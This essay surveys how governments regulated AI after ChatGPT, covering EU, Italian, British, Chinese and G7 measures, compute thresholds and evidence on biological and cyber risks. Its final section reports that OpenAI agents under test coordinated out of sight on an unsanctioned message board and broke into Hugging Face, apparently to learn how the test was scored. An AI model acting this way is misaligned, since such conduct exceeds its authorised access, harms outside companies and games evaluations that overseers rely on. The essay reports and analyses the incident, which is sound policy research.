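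ChatGPT's influence is easier to see in the text that Parliament approved on 14 June 2023. Parliament added an article on foundation models, the large models that companies use to build many different products. Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note to the member states' ambassadors, explains how this differed from the Council's approach. The Council's version would have given OpenAI duties because an employer might use its system to screen applicants, while Parliament's would have given it duties simply for releasing the model. None of the Council's earlier drafts had put duties on developers for the models themselves. Parliament's text would have required developers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, and makers of generative models to also publish a summary of the copyrighted material they used in training.

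Negotiators for the Council and Parliament made progress in October, but on 18 November France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against binding rules for foundation models. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reports that they argued the risks lay in how people apply AI and not in the technology itself. They wanted developers to follow a code of conduct and publish fact sheets about their models. A company would face sanctions only after breaking the code repeatedly.

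France had gone from bringing general-purpose systems into the law to trying to keep foundation models out of it. One reason was that Europe now had its own developers to protect. Aleph Alpha in Germany and Mistral, a Paris start-up only a few months old, were pressing for lighter rules. The excitement after ChatGPT had strengthened both the case for regulating such models and the lobbying against it.

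The quarrel could have sunk the whole law. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) warned that European elections were due the following summer, so a failure in December might cause a long delay or worse. Spain, which held the chair, offered a compromise on 28 November, and the two sides reached a deal on 8 December after three days of talks. Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues (2024), in *Securing the Future of GenAI*, and *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describe the resulting duties, which come in two tiers:

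- Every developer of a general-purpose AI model must publish information about its training data and give companies that build on the model the documentation they need.
- Developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable that they could seriously harm society as a whole, must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattacks. The Act presumes that a model belongs here if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

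Both sides gave something up. The Spanish draft would have made every developer evaluate its models, but the Act requires this only in the upper tier. France, Germany and Italy got the codes they wanted, but as codes of practice that companies can use to show that they comply with a binding law. Developers of openly downloadable models also gained an exemption from most of the duties. The 6 December draft, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), already contained a version of this exemption. The Commission got a new AI Office to enforce the rules on models, while national authorities kept most of the supervision of AI systems. Member states approved the technical details on 2 February 2024 (Kroet, 2024, *EU countries approve technical details of AI Act*).

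*Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) concludes that ChatGPT caught European policymakers off guard and led to a separate set of rules for general-purpose AI. This is right about the rules for models but overstated for general-purpose AI as a whole. Without ChatGPT, the EU would almost certainly still have passed an AI Act with some duties for general-purpose systems, which the Commission would have written later. The duties on model developers, the upper tier and the AI Office's powers over models probably result from the surprise. But a year passed between ChatGPT's launch and the deal on the Act, so lawmakers were also reacting to GPT-4, the expert warnings of spring 2023 and each other.

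### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, could act much faster because it already had a law to apply. On 20 March 2023 it received a report that a data breach had affected ChatGPT users' conversations and subscribers' payment information. On 31 March it announced a temporary ban (Privacy Laws & Business, *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*).

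The legal basis was the GDPR, the EU's general privacy law, which had applied since 2018. The Garante objected that OpenAI did not properly tell people how it used their data. DataGuidance (2023) reports two more complaints, that ChatGPT's statements about people were sometimes false and that OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its own terms set a minimum age of 13.

Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023), published on 12 April, set out the regulator's conditions for lifting the ban. OpenAI had until the end of the month to publish a clear privacy notice and to stop citing its contract with users as the legal ground for training on their data. It also had to let people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, correct or erase false information about themselves. It had until the end of September to add a proper age check. ChatGPT was available in Italy again on 28 April, after OpenAI said it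 had met the demands (The Hill's *OpenAI* (2023)).

The Garante was following an old policy when it banned ChatGPT. It had fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, in February 2022, before ChatGPT was released. A much less capable chatbot with the same faults and as many users would have broken the same rules. It is debatable whether missing notices and age checks justified cutting off a whole country, but the Garante identified specific faults and got changes to the product within a month.

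### Britain's change of course

In Britain, ChatGPT at first made little visible difference. The government published its white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, on 29 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch and two weeks after GPT-4's, but the paper continued a plan from July 2022. Existing regulators would apply five principles, such as fairness and transparency, within their own fields. The government proposed no new regulator and, for the time being, no new law. It discussed large language models but thought it premature to regulate them specifically.

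The new measures came over the next seven months:

- 24 April: the government commits its first funding to a taskforce on foundation models.
- 24 May: Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.
- 7 June: Sunak announces that Britain will host a summit on AI safety.
- 1–2 November: the summit takes place at Bletchley Park, and the government launches the AI Safety Institute, which grows out of the taskforce.

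When the government announced the taskforce's funding in April, it talked mostly about helping Britain build and adopt foundation models safely. By the autumn, under Ian Hogarth, the taskforce was mainly examining the dangers of other people's models. Kingdon's theory predicts this kind of change, since adapting a body that already has a budget is quicker than creating a new one.

ChatGPT's launch alone probably did not change Britain's course, because the white paper came out well after it. GPT-4 and the warnings from researchers and company heads that spring are more likely causes. Sunak's ambition also contributed. He said in June that he wanted Britain to be the home of global AI safety regulation, and a summit was an easy way to claim that role.

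Britain mostly added to its existing policy. The taskforce and the institute had no legal powers, and the white paper's principles stayed in place. Cheung's argument that Britain changed its approach because of a perceived crisis therefore applies more to the government's spending and diplomacy than to its regulation. The white paper would probably have appeared in much the same form without the surprise, but there is no sign that anyone in government had already planned a summit or a body to test frontier models.

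### What governments and companies agreed at Bletchley

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States, China, India, Brazil and Nigeria, signed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the EU. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop risk-based policies, and support an international network of research on frontier AI safety. The declaration assigned developers of frontier models the main responsibility for making them safe, but it set no rules for companies and gave governments no inspection rights.

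Christodorescu and colleagues compared the declaration with earlier international agreements. Fairness, transparency, human oversight and most of its other general themes had already appeared in principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019. The new parts covered deceptive AI-generated content and highly capable general-purpose models, which people might use for cyberattacks or biological weapons, or which their developers might fail to understand and control. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the image generators had made these subjects prominent.

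The agreement on testing was a separate document with fewer parties. On the second day, ten countries and the EU agreed with leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta, that governments should take part in testing frontier models for dangers to national security and society, before and after release. China was not a party. The agreement did not bind the companies, and they did not promise to give any particular government a model by a particular date or to hold back a model that did badly in the tests.

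G7 leaders began the Hiroshima process on AI at their summit in May 2023, and on 30 October they published a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Many of its eleven actions, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, repeated what American companies had promised the White House in July. The code also extended the OECD's existing principles to advanced AI.

Less than three weeks after the code was published, France, Germany and Italy, all G7 members, cited the Hiroshima principles as the model for the self-regulation they wanted instead of binding European rules.

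### China's rules before and after ChatGPT

China's regulators were already thinking about chatbots before ChatGPT. On 25 November 2022, five days before its launch, they issued rules on "deep synthesis", their term for AI-generated media. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) attributes the rules to alarm over face-swap videos between 2017 and 2020. Chinese technology companies had persuaded officials to adopt the blander term because "deepfakes" sounded sinister.

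The *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), in AGORA's English text, covered question-and-answer dialogue as well as fake videos. Companies had to verify users' identities, check what users typed and what the system produced, and label text from "smart dialogue" services if it might mislead the public.

Officials had written these rules mainly with fakes in mind, and included little about how to train a large language model. But the rules already applied to chatbots, and later regulations relied on them, so *"The Chicken Or The Egg" Of AI Regulation* (Neuillé, 2025) goes too far in arguing that ChatGPT made them obsolete almost at once, down to their terminology.

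The Chinese government first responded by tightening control. *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2024) reports that by February 2023 the authorities had told Tencent and Ant Group to keep ChatGPT off their platforms. On 11 April the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator and censor, published a draft regulation on generative AI. Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* calls the draft a "makeshift effort" to assert control over what language models produce.

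Three months later, on 10 July, the CAC and six other agencies issued a much looser final version. The comparison below uses Huang, Toner and colleagues' (2023) translation of the draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, and AGORA's (2023) translation of the final version, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*.

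| Subject | Draft of April 2023 | Final measures of July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research and development as well as public services | Public services only |
| Training data | Developers must be able to ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Developers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Developers must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
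| Forbidden content | Developers must retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Developers must stop and remove it, correct the model and report it, with no fixed deadline |
| Security assessment | Every public service | Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Users' real identities | Required | Not mentioned |
| Fines specific to the measures | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious violations | None |

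The demand for accurate training data mattered most, because no developer could have met it. Large language models learn from huge amounts of internet text, much of which is wrong. The fines mattered less, since the maximum was about $14,000 by the conversion in the Library of Congress's *China* (2023).

Some of the other changes were smaller than they look. Chatbot companies still had to verify their users' identities under the deep synthesis rules, use training data from lawful sources, and ensure that their systems upheld the "Core Socialist Values". Sun and Zeng report in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* that by early September eleven companies had registered their algorithms and received approval to offer services to the public. Zhang describes this as the first licensing requirement for generative AI in any country. So even after loosening its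 rules, China had something close to the licences that Sam Altman had recommended to the US Senate and that Congress never created.

### Why a surprise led China to loosen its rules

ChatGPT embarrassed China's leaders by showing that their country was behind. Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) explains that many officials had believed China was level with the United States or ahead of it in important areas of AI, such as facial recognition, so they had felt able to regulate technology companies harshly. After ChatGPT, they worried more about catching up.

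A weak economy and American export controls added to Chinese officials' worry. China's economy grew by only 3.1 percent in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023. In October 2022, the United States had imposed export controls on the advanced chips used to train large models. The controls had a modest effect at first, but Chinese officials couldn't have known that. Zhang adds that the state had little reason to be strict with AI companies because it was a large investor in them and a customer of theirs, and that AI's harms did not yet seem to threaten political stability.

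In late April 2023, between the draft and the final measures, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top 24 officials, called for attention to the development of general AI. Heide notes in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* that no earlier account of a Politburo meeting had included support for such systems. Within weeks, the city of Beijing had plans to subsidise computing power and collect training data for companies building large models.

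Chinese scholars published detailed criticisms of the draft, and companies lobbied against it. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Baidu, which had released a limited version of its own chatbot a month before the draft, was especially active. According to Sun and Zeng, the regulator, the CAC, approved the final text internally on 23 May, six weeks after the draft and less than two weeks after the public consultation closed.

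The CAC, whose main job is controlling information, wrote the draft measures alone, but six other agencies joined it in issuing the final version. The National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, was listed second. The Carnegie Endowment treats this order as a sign of influence in the Chinese bureaucracy. The change fits the pattern Baumgartner and Jones describe, in which policy changes once an issue reaches officials with a different view of it.

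According to the Carnegie Endowment, China's leaders generally loosen control over technology when they feel weak and tighten it when they feel strong. This pattern fits 2023 well, but it rests on only a few changes of direction since 2017. The Endowment also says that confidence in technology and the health of the economy rose and fell together until 2025, so the earlier record can't show which mattered more. If the economy had been strong, the CAC might have kept its strict draft even after the shock of ChatGPT.

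Both versions of China's regulation followed the surprise of ChatGPT, but one was far stricter than the other. ChatGPT therefore explains why China wrote new rules in 2023 much better than it explains their content. The CAC had already regulated recommendation algorithms and synthetic media, so it would probably have regulated large language models before long anyway. The surprise made the CAC act sooner, and it also involved people who wanted China to have its own ChatGPT.

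### How fast each government moved

How quickly each government acted depended more on legal procedure than on alarm. The Garante could enforce an existing law, and the CAC could issue a regulation without a parliamentary vote. Britain's government moved quickly by spending money and inviting people to a meeting, while the EU needed the European Parliament and the member states to agree. The last column of the table counts from ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022.

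| Government | What existed before ChatGPT | What changed | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | A proposed AI Act, and a Council draft with duties for some general-purpose systems | Duties on developers of general-purpose models, and an AI Office to enforce them | Political deal after 12 months; law in force after 20 |
| Italy | The GDPR and a regulator willing to use it | A temporary ban on ChatGPT, with no new law | 4 months; ban lifted after 5 |
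| Britain | A plan to rely on existing regulators | A taskforce, a safety institute and a summit, with no new law | Taskforce funded after 5 months; summit and institute after 11 |
| China | Binding rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media | Separate rules for generative AI, and more state support for large models | Draft after 4 months; final measures after 7 |
| G7 | The OECD's principles of 2019 | A voluntary code of conduct for developers | 11 months |

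## Whether training compute was the right trigger for the rules

Biden's executive order and the EU's AI Act both placed duties on the developers of the most powerful models. Both identified those models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Officials were worried about what models could do, so compute was a good trigger only as long as it was a good guide to a model's capabilities.

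### Why the drafters chose compute

By 2023, researchers had known for about three years that language models improve fairly predictably with more training computation, in patterns known as scaling laws. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes compute thresholds as a simple but imprecise way to use these patterns. The rules use the amount of training computation to identify models that might be dangerous, which are then examined more closely.

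The obvious alternatives to training compute were worse. Parameter counts would have been misleading, because in 2022 DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla outperformed a model four times as large that was trained with about the same compute but on less text. A model's users and revenue can't be measured until after its release. Tests for dangerous abilities can't be run until there is a model to test, and few good tests existed in 2023. Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use, because it has to reserve the chips.

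Using compute as the trigger also exempted small companies. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $60 million and probably took about 2 × 10^25 operations. At that price, a company would have had to spend roughly $30 million on one training run to reach the European threshold and $300 million to reach the American one. Universities and nearly all start-ups spent far less than either amount, which made the thresholds easier to agree on.

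### What the thresholds did

The order had one threshold for models in general, a much lower one for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, and another for computing clusters. The AI Act had a single threshold for its upper tier.

| What the rule covered | Threshold | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| US order: models in general | More than 10^26 operations | The developer had to report its training plans, its protection of the model's weights and the results of its safety tests |
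| US order: models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | The same reports |
| US order: computing clusters | Capacity of 10^20 operations per second | The owner had to report the cluster's location and total computing power |
| AI Act: general-purpose models | More than 10^25 operations | The Act presumes systemic risk, so the developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it |

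A cluster of the size set in the order could in theory perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days. Real training runs use less than half of a cluster's theoretical capacity, so a month is more realistic. The government would therefore have known about the clusters as well as the models.

The biological threshold was a thousand times lower because models of DNA and proteins are much smaller than chatbots, and a threshold meant for chatbots would have missed them all. But the scaling laws used to justify the general threshold came mostly from language models. The order did not explain why danger from a biological model should begin at 10^23 operations, and the drafters had little evidence to guide them.

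Neither general threshold was final. The Commerce Department was supposed to replace the American one and keep its replacement up to date. In Europe, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, but may argue that its model is not dangerous enough for the upper tier. The Commission can also change the threshold, or place a model that falls below it in that tier on other grounds, such as how many businesses use it.

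### Working out a model's training compute

Anyone who knows a language model's size and how much text it learned from can estimate its training compute with a simple rule:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. For each token, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter.

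DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. So its training took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24 operations. (With all 671 billion parameters, the answer would be 6 × 10^25, well above the European threshold, but most of those operations never took place.)

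OpenAI has not published the training figures for GPT-4, so outside estimates of its compute rely on leaked ones. Meta did publish the training figures for Llama 3.1, which it released in July 2024.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (leaked figures) | 280 billion | 13 trillion | 2.2 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
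| Llama 3.1 (largest version) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |

In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 did better than Llama 3.1 on most subjects, although it came out only five months later and had used less than a tenth of the compute. V3's training compute was about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. DeepSeek trained V3 further to produce R1, the model that alarmed Washington in January 2025. R1 would not have met either threshold, because the extra training would have had to triple the total compute to reach even the European one.

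### Hooker's criticism and the defence

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then ran the research lab of the AI company Cohere, published the best-known criticism of compute thresholds in July 2024. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is very uncertain and changes quickly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her conclusion that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

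That paper lists several ways a model can become more capable without much more training. A user can let it work for longer on each question. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one, a method called distillation, and get similar abilities with much less compute. A developer can also adapt an existing model to a new purpose, typically with less than 1 percent of the compute used to train the original.

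Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend compute as a first filter. They argue that crossing a threshold should lead to notification and closer examination, such as tests and a risk assessment. The results of that examination, rather than the amount of compute, should help decide which precautions a developer must take. They also want regulators to update the thresholds and combine them with other measures.

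Neither Hooker nor her opponents think that compute measures danger. They disagree about whether it is good enough as a crude first filter. The second-stage examination can clear a harmless model that crosses the threshold, with some paperwork, but it cannot catch a dangerous model that stays below, because nobody examines that model.

In 2025, people who studied the thresholds worried mostly that the rules would cover harmless models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028 and 81 would exceed 10^26, with the number growing faster each year. Regulators might not keep up, and many of the developers covered would be far from the frontier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, concluded that regulators would have to oversee a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

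### Whether the choice was reasonable in 2023

Compute was a reasonable choice for the American order. Its drafters wanted to know who was training models larger than GPT-4 and what the developers' tests had found. The strongest models at the time had also used the most compute, and the threshold was about five times GPT-4's estimated figure, so it applied only to the next generation. If it covered a model that didn't need scrutiny, the developer would only have had to file some reports. This reporting requirement almost exactly matches Heim and Koessler's description of a first filter.

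The European choice is harder to defend because crossing 10^25 floating-point operations brings much more than a duty to report. GPT-4 was already above that threshold, and nobody had shown that it posed a systemic risk. However, a developer can contest the presumption of systemic risk, and the measures it must take depend on the risks it finds. Negotiators had no better measure available when they had to settle the matter in December 2023, and any number they picked would have been partly a guess.

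Developers were already learning to train models more efficiently, so a fixed threshold would become outdated. The drafters evidently knew this, because both texts let officials change the figure. The biological threshold is the weakest of the choices, but the only consequence of a bad guess there was an unnecessary report or a missing one.

### How reasoning models weakened the link

OpenAI's o1, which came out in preview nine months after negotiators in Brussels reached their deal, was the first widely known reasoning model. Developers train such models in two stages. In the first, called pretraining, the model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In the second, called reinforcement learning, it attempts problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming and receives rewards for correct answers. This teaches the model to work through problems at length, so it uses more computation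 for each answer.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published figures in December 2026 that show how much the second stage of training can add. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better in pretraining than the company's reasoning model o3 but scored lower, at 137 to 149. The comparison is rough because the two companies measure pretraining on different text and the scores come from tests with different settings.

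Overall progress also sped up at about that time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on Epoch's index had risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. That date roughly matches the rise of reasoning models. The timing doesn't prove that they caused the speedup, but it is what one would expect if developers had found a new way to improve models besides making the first stage of training bigger.

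A legal threshold can include the second stage. The AI Act counts all the computation that improves a model before its release, and Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that California's SB 53 does too. Neither law counts the computation a model uses to answer questions. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so DeepSeek-V3 would use about 7 × 10^15 operations to write 100,000 tokens of working for one hard problem, or roughly two billionths of what its training took. Letting a model work on a problem a hundred times longer may greatly increase what it can do without changing its legal status.

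This gap has probably grown. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) argues that some recent models keep improving when they spend more computation on a task than they ever spent on one in training. Earlier models stopped improving at about that limit. If Tillman is right, a test at the time of release can also understate what a model will do for a user with a large budget, so using test results instead of training compute as the trigger would not completely solve the problem.

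### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

Developers generally keep their training compute secret, so for years the debate relied on outside estimates. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic said that it trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Many used considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Counting reinforcement learning would therefore not have put those models above the American threshold.

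McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute Claude needed, and that much of the recent improvement had come from better algorithms. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he also said that relying on the 10^26 threshold had left an incident at Hugging Face outside the rules. In that incident, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the company's platform for sharing AI models. McCandlish works for a competitor of OpenAI, but if he is right, relying on the threshold has already led to the more serious of the two mistakes.

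The word "most" allows for exceptions, which Anthropic did not name. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks that Anthropic's strongest models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, may have taken more than 10^26 operations to train, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. This is a guess, and Nesov's earlier guess for the Opus 4 models was about four times too high. If the new guess is correct, a threshold of 10^26 would still cover the best models but not others that are nearly as good.

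Nesov's revision also qualifies one of the original arguments for compute, that it is easy to measure. A developer can measure it easily, but an outsider who studies the subject closely can be wrong by a factor of four. A government that relies on a compute threshold therefore has to trust developers' reports or have a way to check them. backslashN draws a gloomier conclusion about treaties that would limit AI by monitoring large data centres, since a secret project might need fewer chips than the treaties' proponents assumed. Nesov answered that this depends on how much compute the really dangerous abilities require.

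### Whether to raise the threshold or lower it

Epoch AI expected that regulators might have to raise their thresholds, while Anthropic wants a lower one. They are looking at different problems. As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford a training run of a given size, so a threshold meant to single out the leaders has to rise. A threshold meant to single out dangerous models has to fall, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed to produce a dangerous ability.

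If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds every year, an ability that took 10^26 operations in late 2023 would take about 4 × 10^24 in late 2026. Dividing the threshold by ten would offset only about two years of such progress.

Anthropic's (2026) framework for American policy proposes rules for developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research and development. An agency would review these criteria at least annually, and a capability threshold might eventually replace the compute threshold. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists the companies this would cover: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta. When Anthropic supported SB 53, it had called 10^26 a starting point. McCandlish expects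 the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently.

David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, objected to a threshold of 10^25 operations when Anthropic's draft bill was circulating in Congress. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as writing that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November he said the threshold was about one-hundredth of the 10^27 operations he associated with leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Four days later, Anthropic's disclosure showed that 10^27 was at least ten times too high for most of its own models.

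Sacks's worry about start-ups would be justified if compute were the only test, since a training run of 10^25 operations gets cheaper every year. It is much less convincing against the framework's version, because a company that spends a billion dollars a year on AI research is not small. But that version would miss an efficient developer with modest revenue, and DeepSeek-V3 would have been below even the lower compute threshold.

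Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, described a further difficulty with choosing any single number. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that companies pace their progress partly by pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Kaplan replied that this measure ignores reinforcement learning, so limiting it could push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which might create safety problems of its own. He prefers to combine several measures, including what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring and how much of the work of building new models AI already does.

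### How well the thresholds have aged

The American threshold was outdated within about three years of Biden's order, when a leading company was advancing the frontier with models that the order would not have required it to report. Trump had revoked the order long before then, so the mismatch did no harm under it, but the figure was adopted or debated in American states and later federal proposals. An administration that had kept the order could have lowered the threshold without asking Congress.

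The European threshold has remained more useful, mainly because it is ten times lower. Nesov's revised estimate implies that training the Opus 4 models took between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, which is above the threshold. But the threshold is becoming a poor guide to which models are dangerous, as a growing number of ordinary models exceed it while efficient ones such as DeepSeek-V3 remain below. The Commission can clear models that turn out to be harmless and add dangerous ones that used little compute, but it has to find the latter without waiting for their developers to report them.

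## Whether the dangers governments cited have appeared

Biden's executive order and the Bletchley Declaration named much the same dangers: help with biological weapons, cyberattack, loss of control over AI, and deception and fraud. Officials worried mostly about what future models could do. By December 2026, models could carry out serious cyberattacks, and some had broken into real companies during tests. The evidence that AI helps amateurs make biological weapons was much weaker. Fraud was common, but surveys did not show how much of it AI had caused.

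### Biological weapons: the experiments of 2024

Two experiments, both from January 2024, tested whether chatbots gave a would-be attacker more help than the internet already did. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a report by the think tank RAND, describes an experiment in which teams of three researchers played attackers. In each of four scenarios, one team planned an attack using only the internet, while two other teams could also use a chatbot. The teams had seven weeks, and eight experts in biology and security then rated how workable the plans were from 1 to 9. The teams with chatbots averaged 3.30 and the others 3.52, a difference that could easily be chance. No team produced a plan that the experts considered satisfactory.

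The study tested chatbots from summer 2023, so they fairly represent the models officials knew when they drafted the order. But the main comparison included only twelve teams, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. Teams using the same chatbot scored 1.23 points higher than the internet-only team in one scenario and 1.20 points lower in another. That chatbot also refused many questions, so the study partly measured how well the chatbot's safeguards worked.

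OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger experiment, with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the experts' version did not refuse dangerous questions. On a ten-point scale of accuracy, experts with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students averaged 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, though OpenAI acknowledged that a study of this size could detect only very large effects.

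Walsh (2024) warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* against treating either result as conclusive. Both studies tested whether people could find information or write a plan, which falls far short of making a weapon. Critics had also objected to a statistical correction in OpenAI's analysis, without which the gains would have been significant.

Matt Clifford had told MPs in November 2023 that the risk from existing models was relatively low, and the two results are consistent with that. They are evidence against the view that GPT-4 was already a serious biological danger, but they are of little help in judging whether governments should have prepared for its successors.

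### Biological weapons: precautions and later evidence

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than its earlier models had, which it described in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Software monitored conversations and blocked a narrow range of information about weapons, and more than 100 security controls protected the model's weights from theft. Anthropic said in the same report that it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed these safeguards, but wanted them working before a model clearly did.

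A month later, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) said the company expected its upcoming models to reach the level it calls "High", at which a model could meaningfully help novices create biological threats. OpenAI considered it unacceptable to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding on safeguards. NTI's *Risky Business* reports that OpenAI soon placed ChatGPT Agent in that category.

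Both companies acted before they had proof, reasoning much as Clifford and Ben Buchanan had in 2023. Anthropic accepted that its filters would sometimes block legitimate questions, even though its business depends on answering them. These decisions are evidence that people with access to the models took the danger seriously, but they don't show that the danger existed.

Researchers still disagree about whether AI models increase the risk of biological weapons. In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that models from 2024 could already guide a motivated user. Their evidence comes from their own conversations with three models, so it does not show that a novice could have followed the advice successfully.

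In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues had 153 people with minimal experience work on a series of stand-in tasks in a real laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. About half could use the leading AI models of the time, without the usual safety filters. Only four of the 77 people with AI finished the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it, though people with AI tended to get further through the intermediate steps. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might also have made no difference or made success somewhat less likely.

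This is the best experiment so far, and it suggests that the danger had not arrived by mid-2025, though that may have changed soon after. Researchers from RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio later reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. They report in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) that the models had often given wrong advice and that models from 2026 were more accurate. If bad advice was part of what held the novices back, a new trial might turn out differently.

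In September 2026, Anthropic said that it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five cases and stresses that Anthropic acted voluntarily. These cases come closer to what governments feared in 2023 than any experiment does, but the users were already scientists. The order's main example was a model that helps people without expertise.

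No AI-assisted biological attack is publicly known, but this is weak evidence that AI has not raised the risk, because biological attacks are rare. Mouton and colleagues cite a database that records only 36 terrorist attacks with biological weapons in 50 years, most of which killed nobody. At that rate, one would expect about two in the three years after Biden's order. If AI had doubled the risk, one would expect about four, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

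### Cyberattack and loss of control in 2026

The evidence on hacking changed within eight months. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that alarmed officials in Washington, became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended test network at Britain's AI Security Institute. The writer Benjamin Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos showed about six months' worth of progress in two months on Anthropic's own index of ability. He thought this might be a fluke or the result of an unusually large training run.

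In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. The evaluation group METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored.

That motive is much pettier than those in most warnings about rogue AI. But the agents coordinated in a way their developer had not authorised and attacked an outside company, so this was a loss of control in the ordinary sense. OpenAI itself called it a "warning shot".

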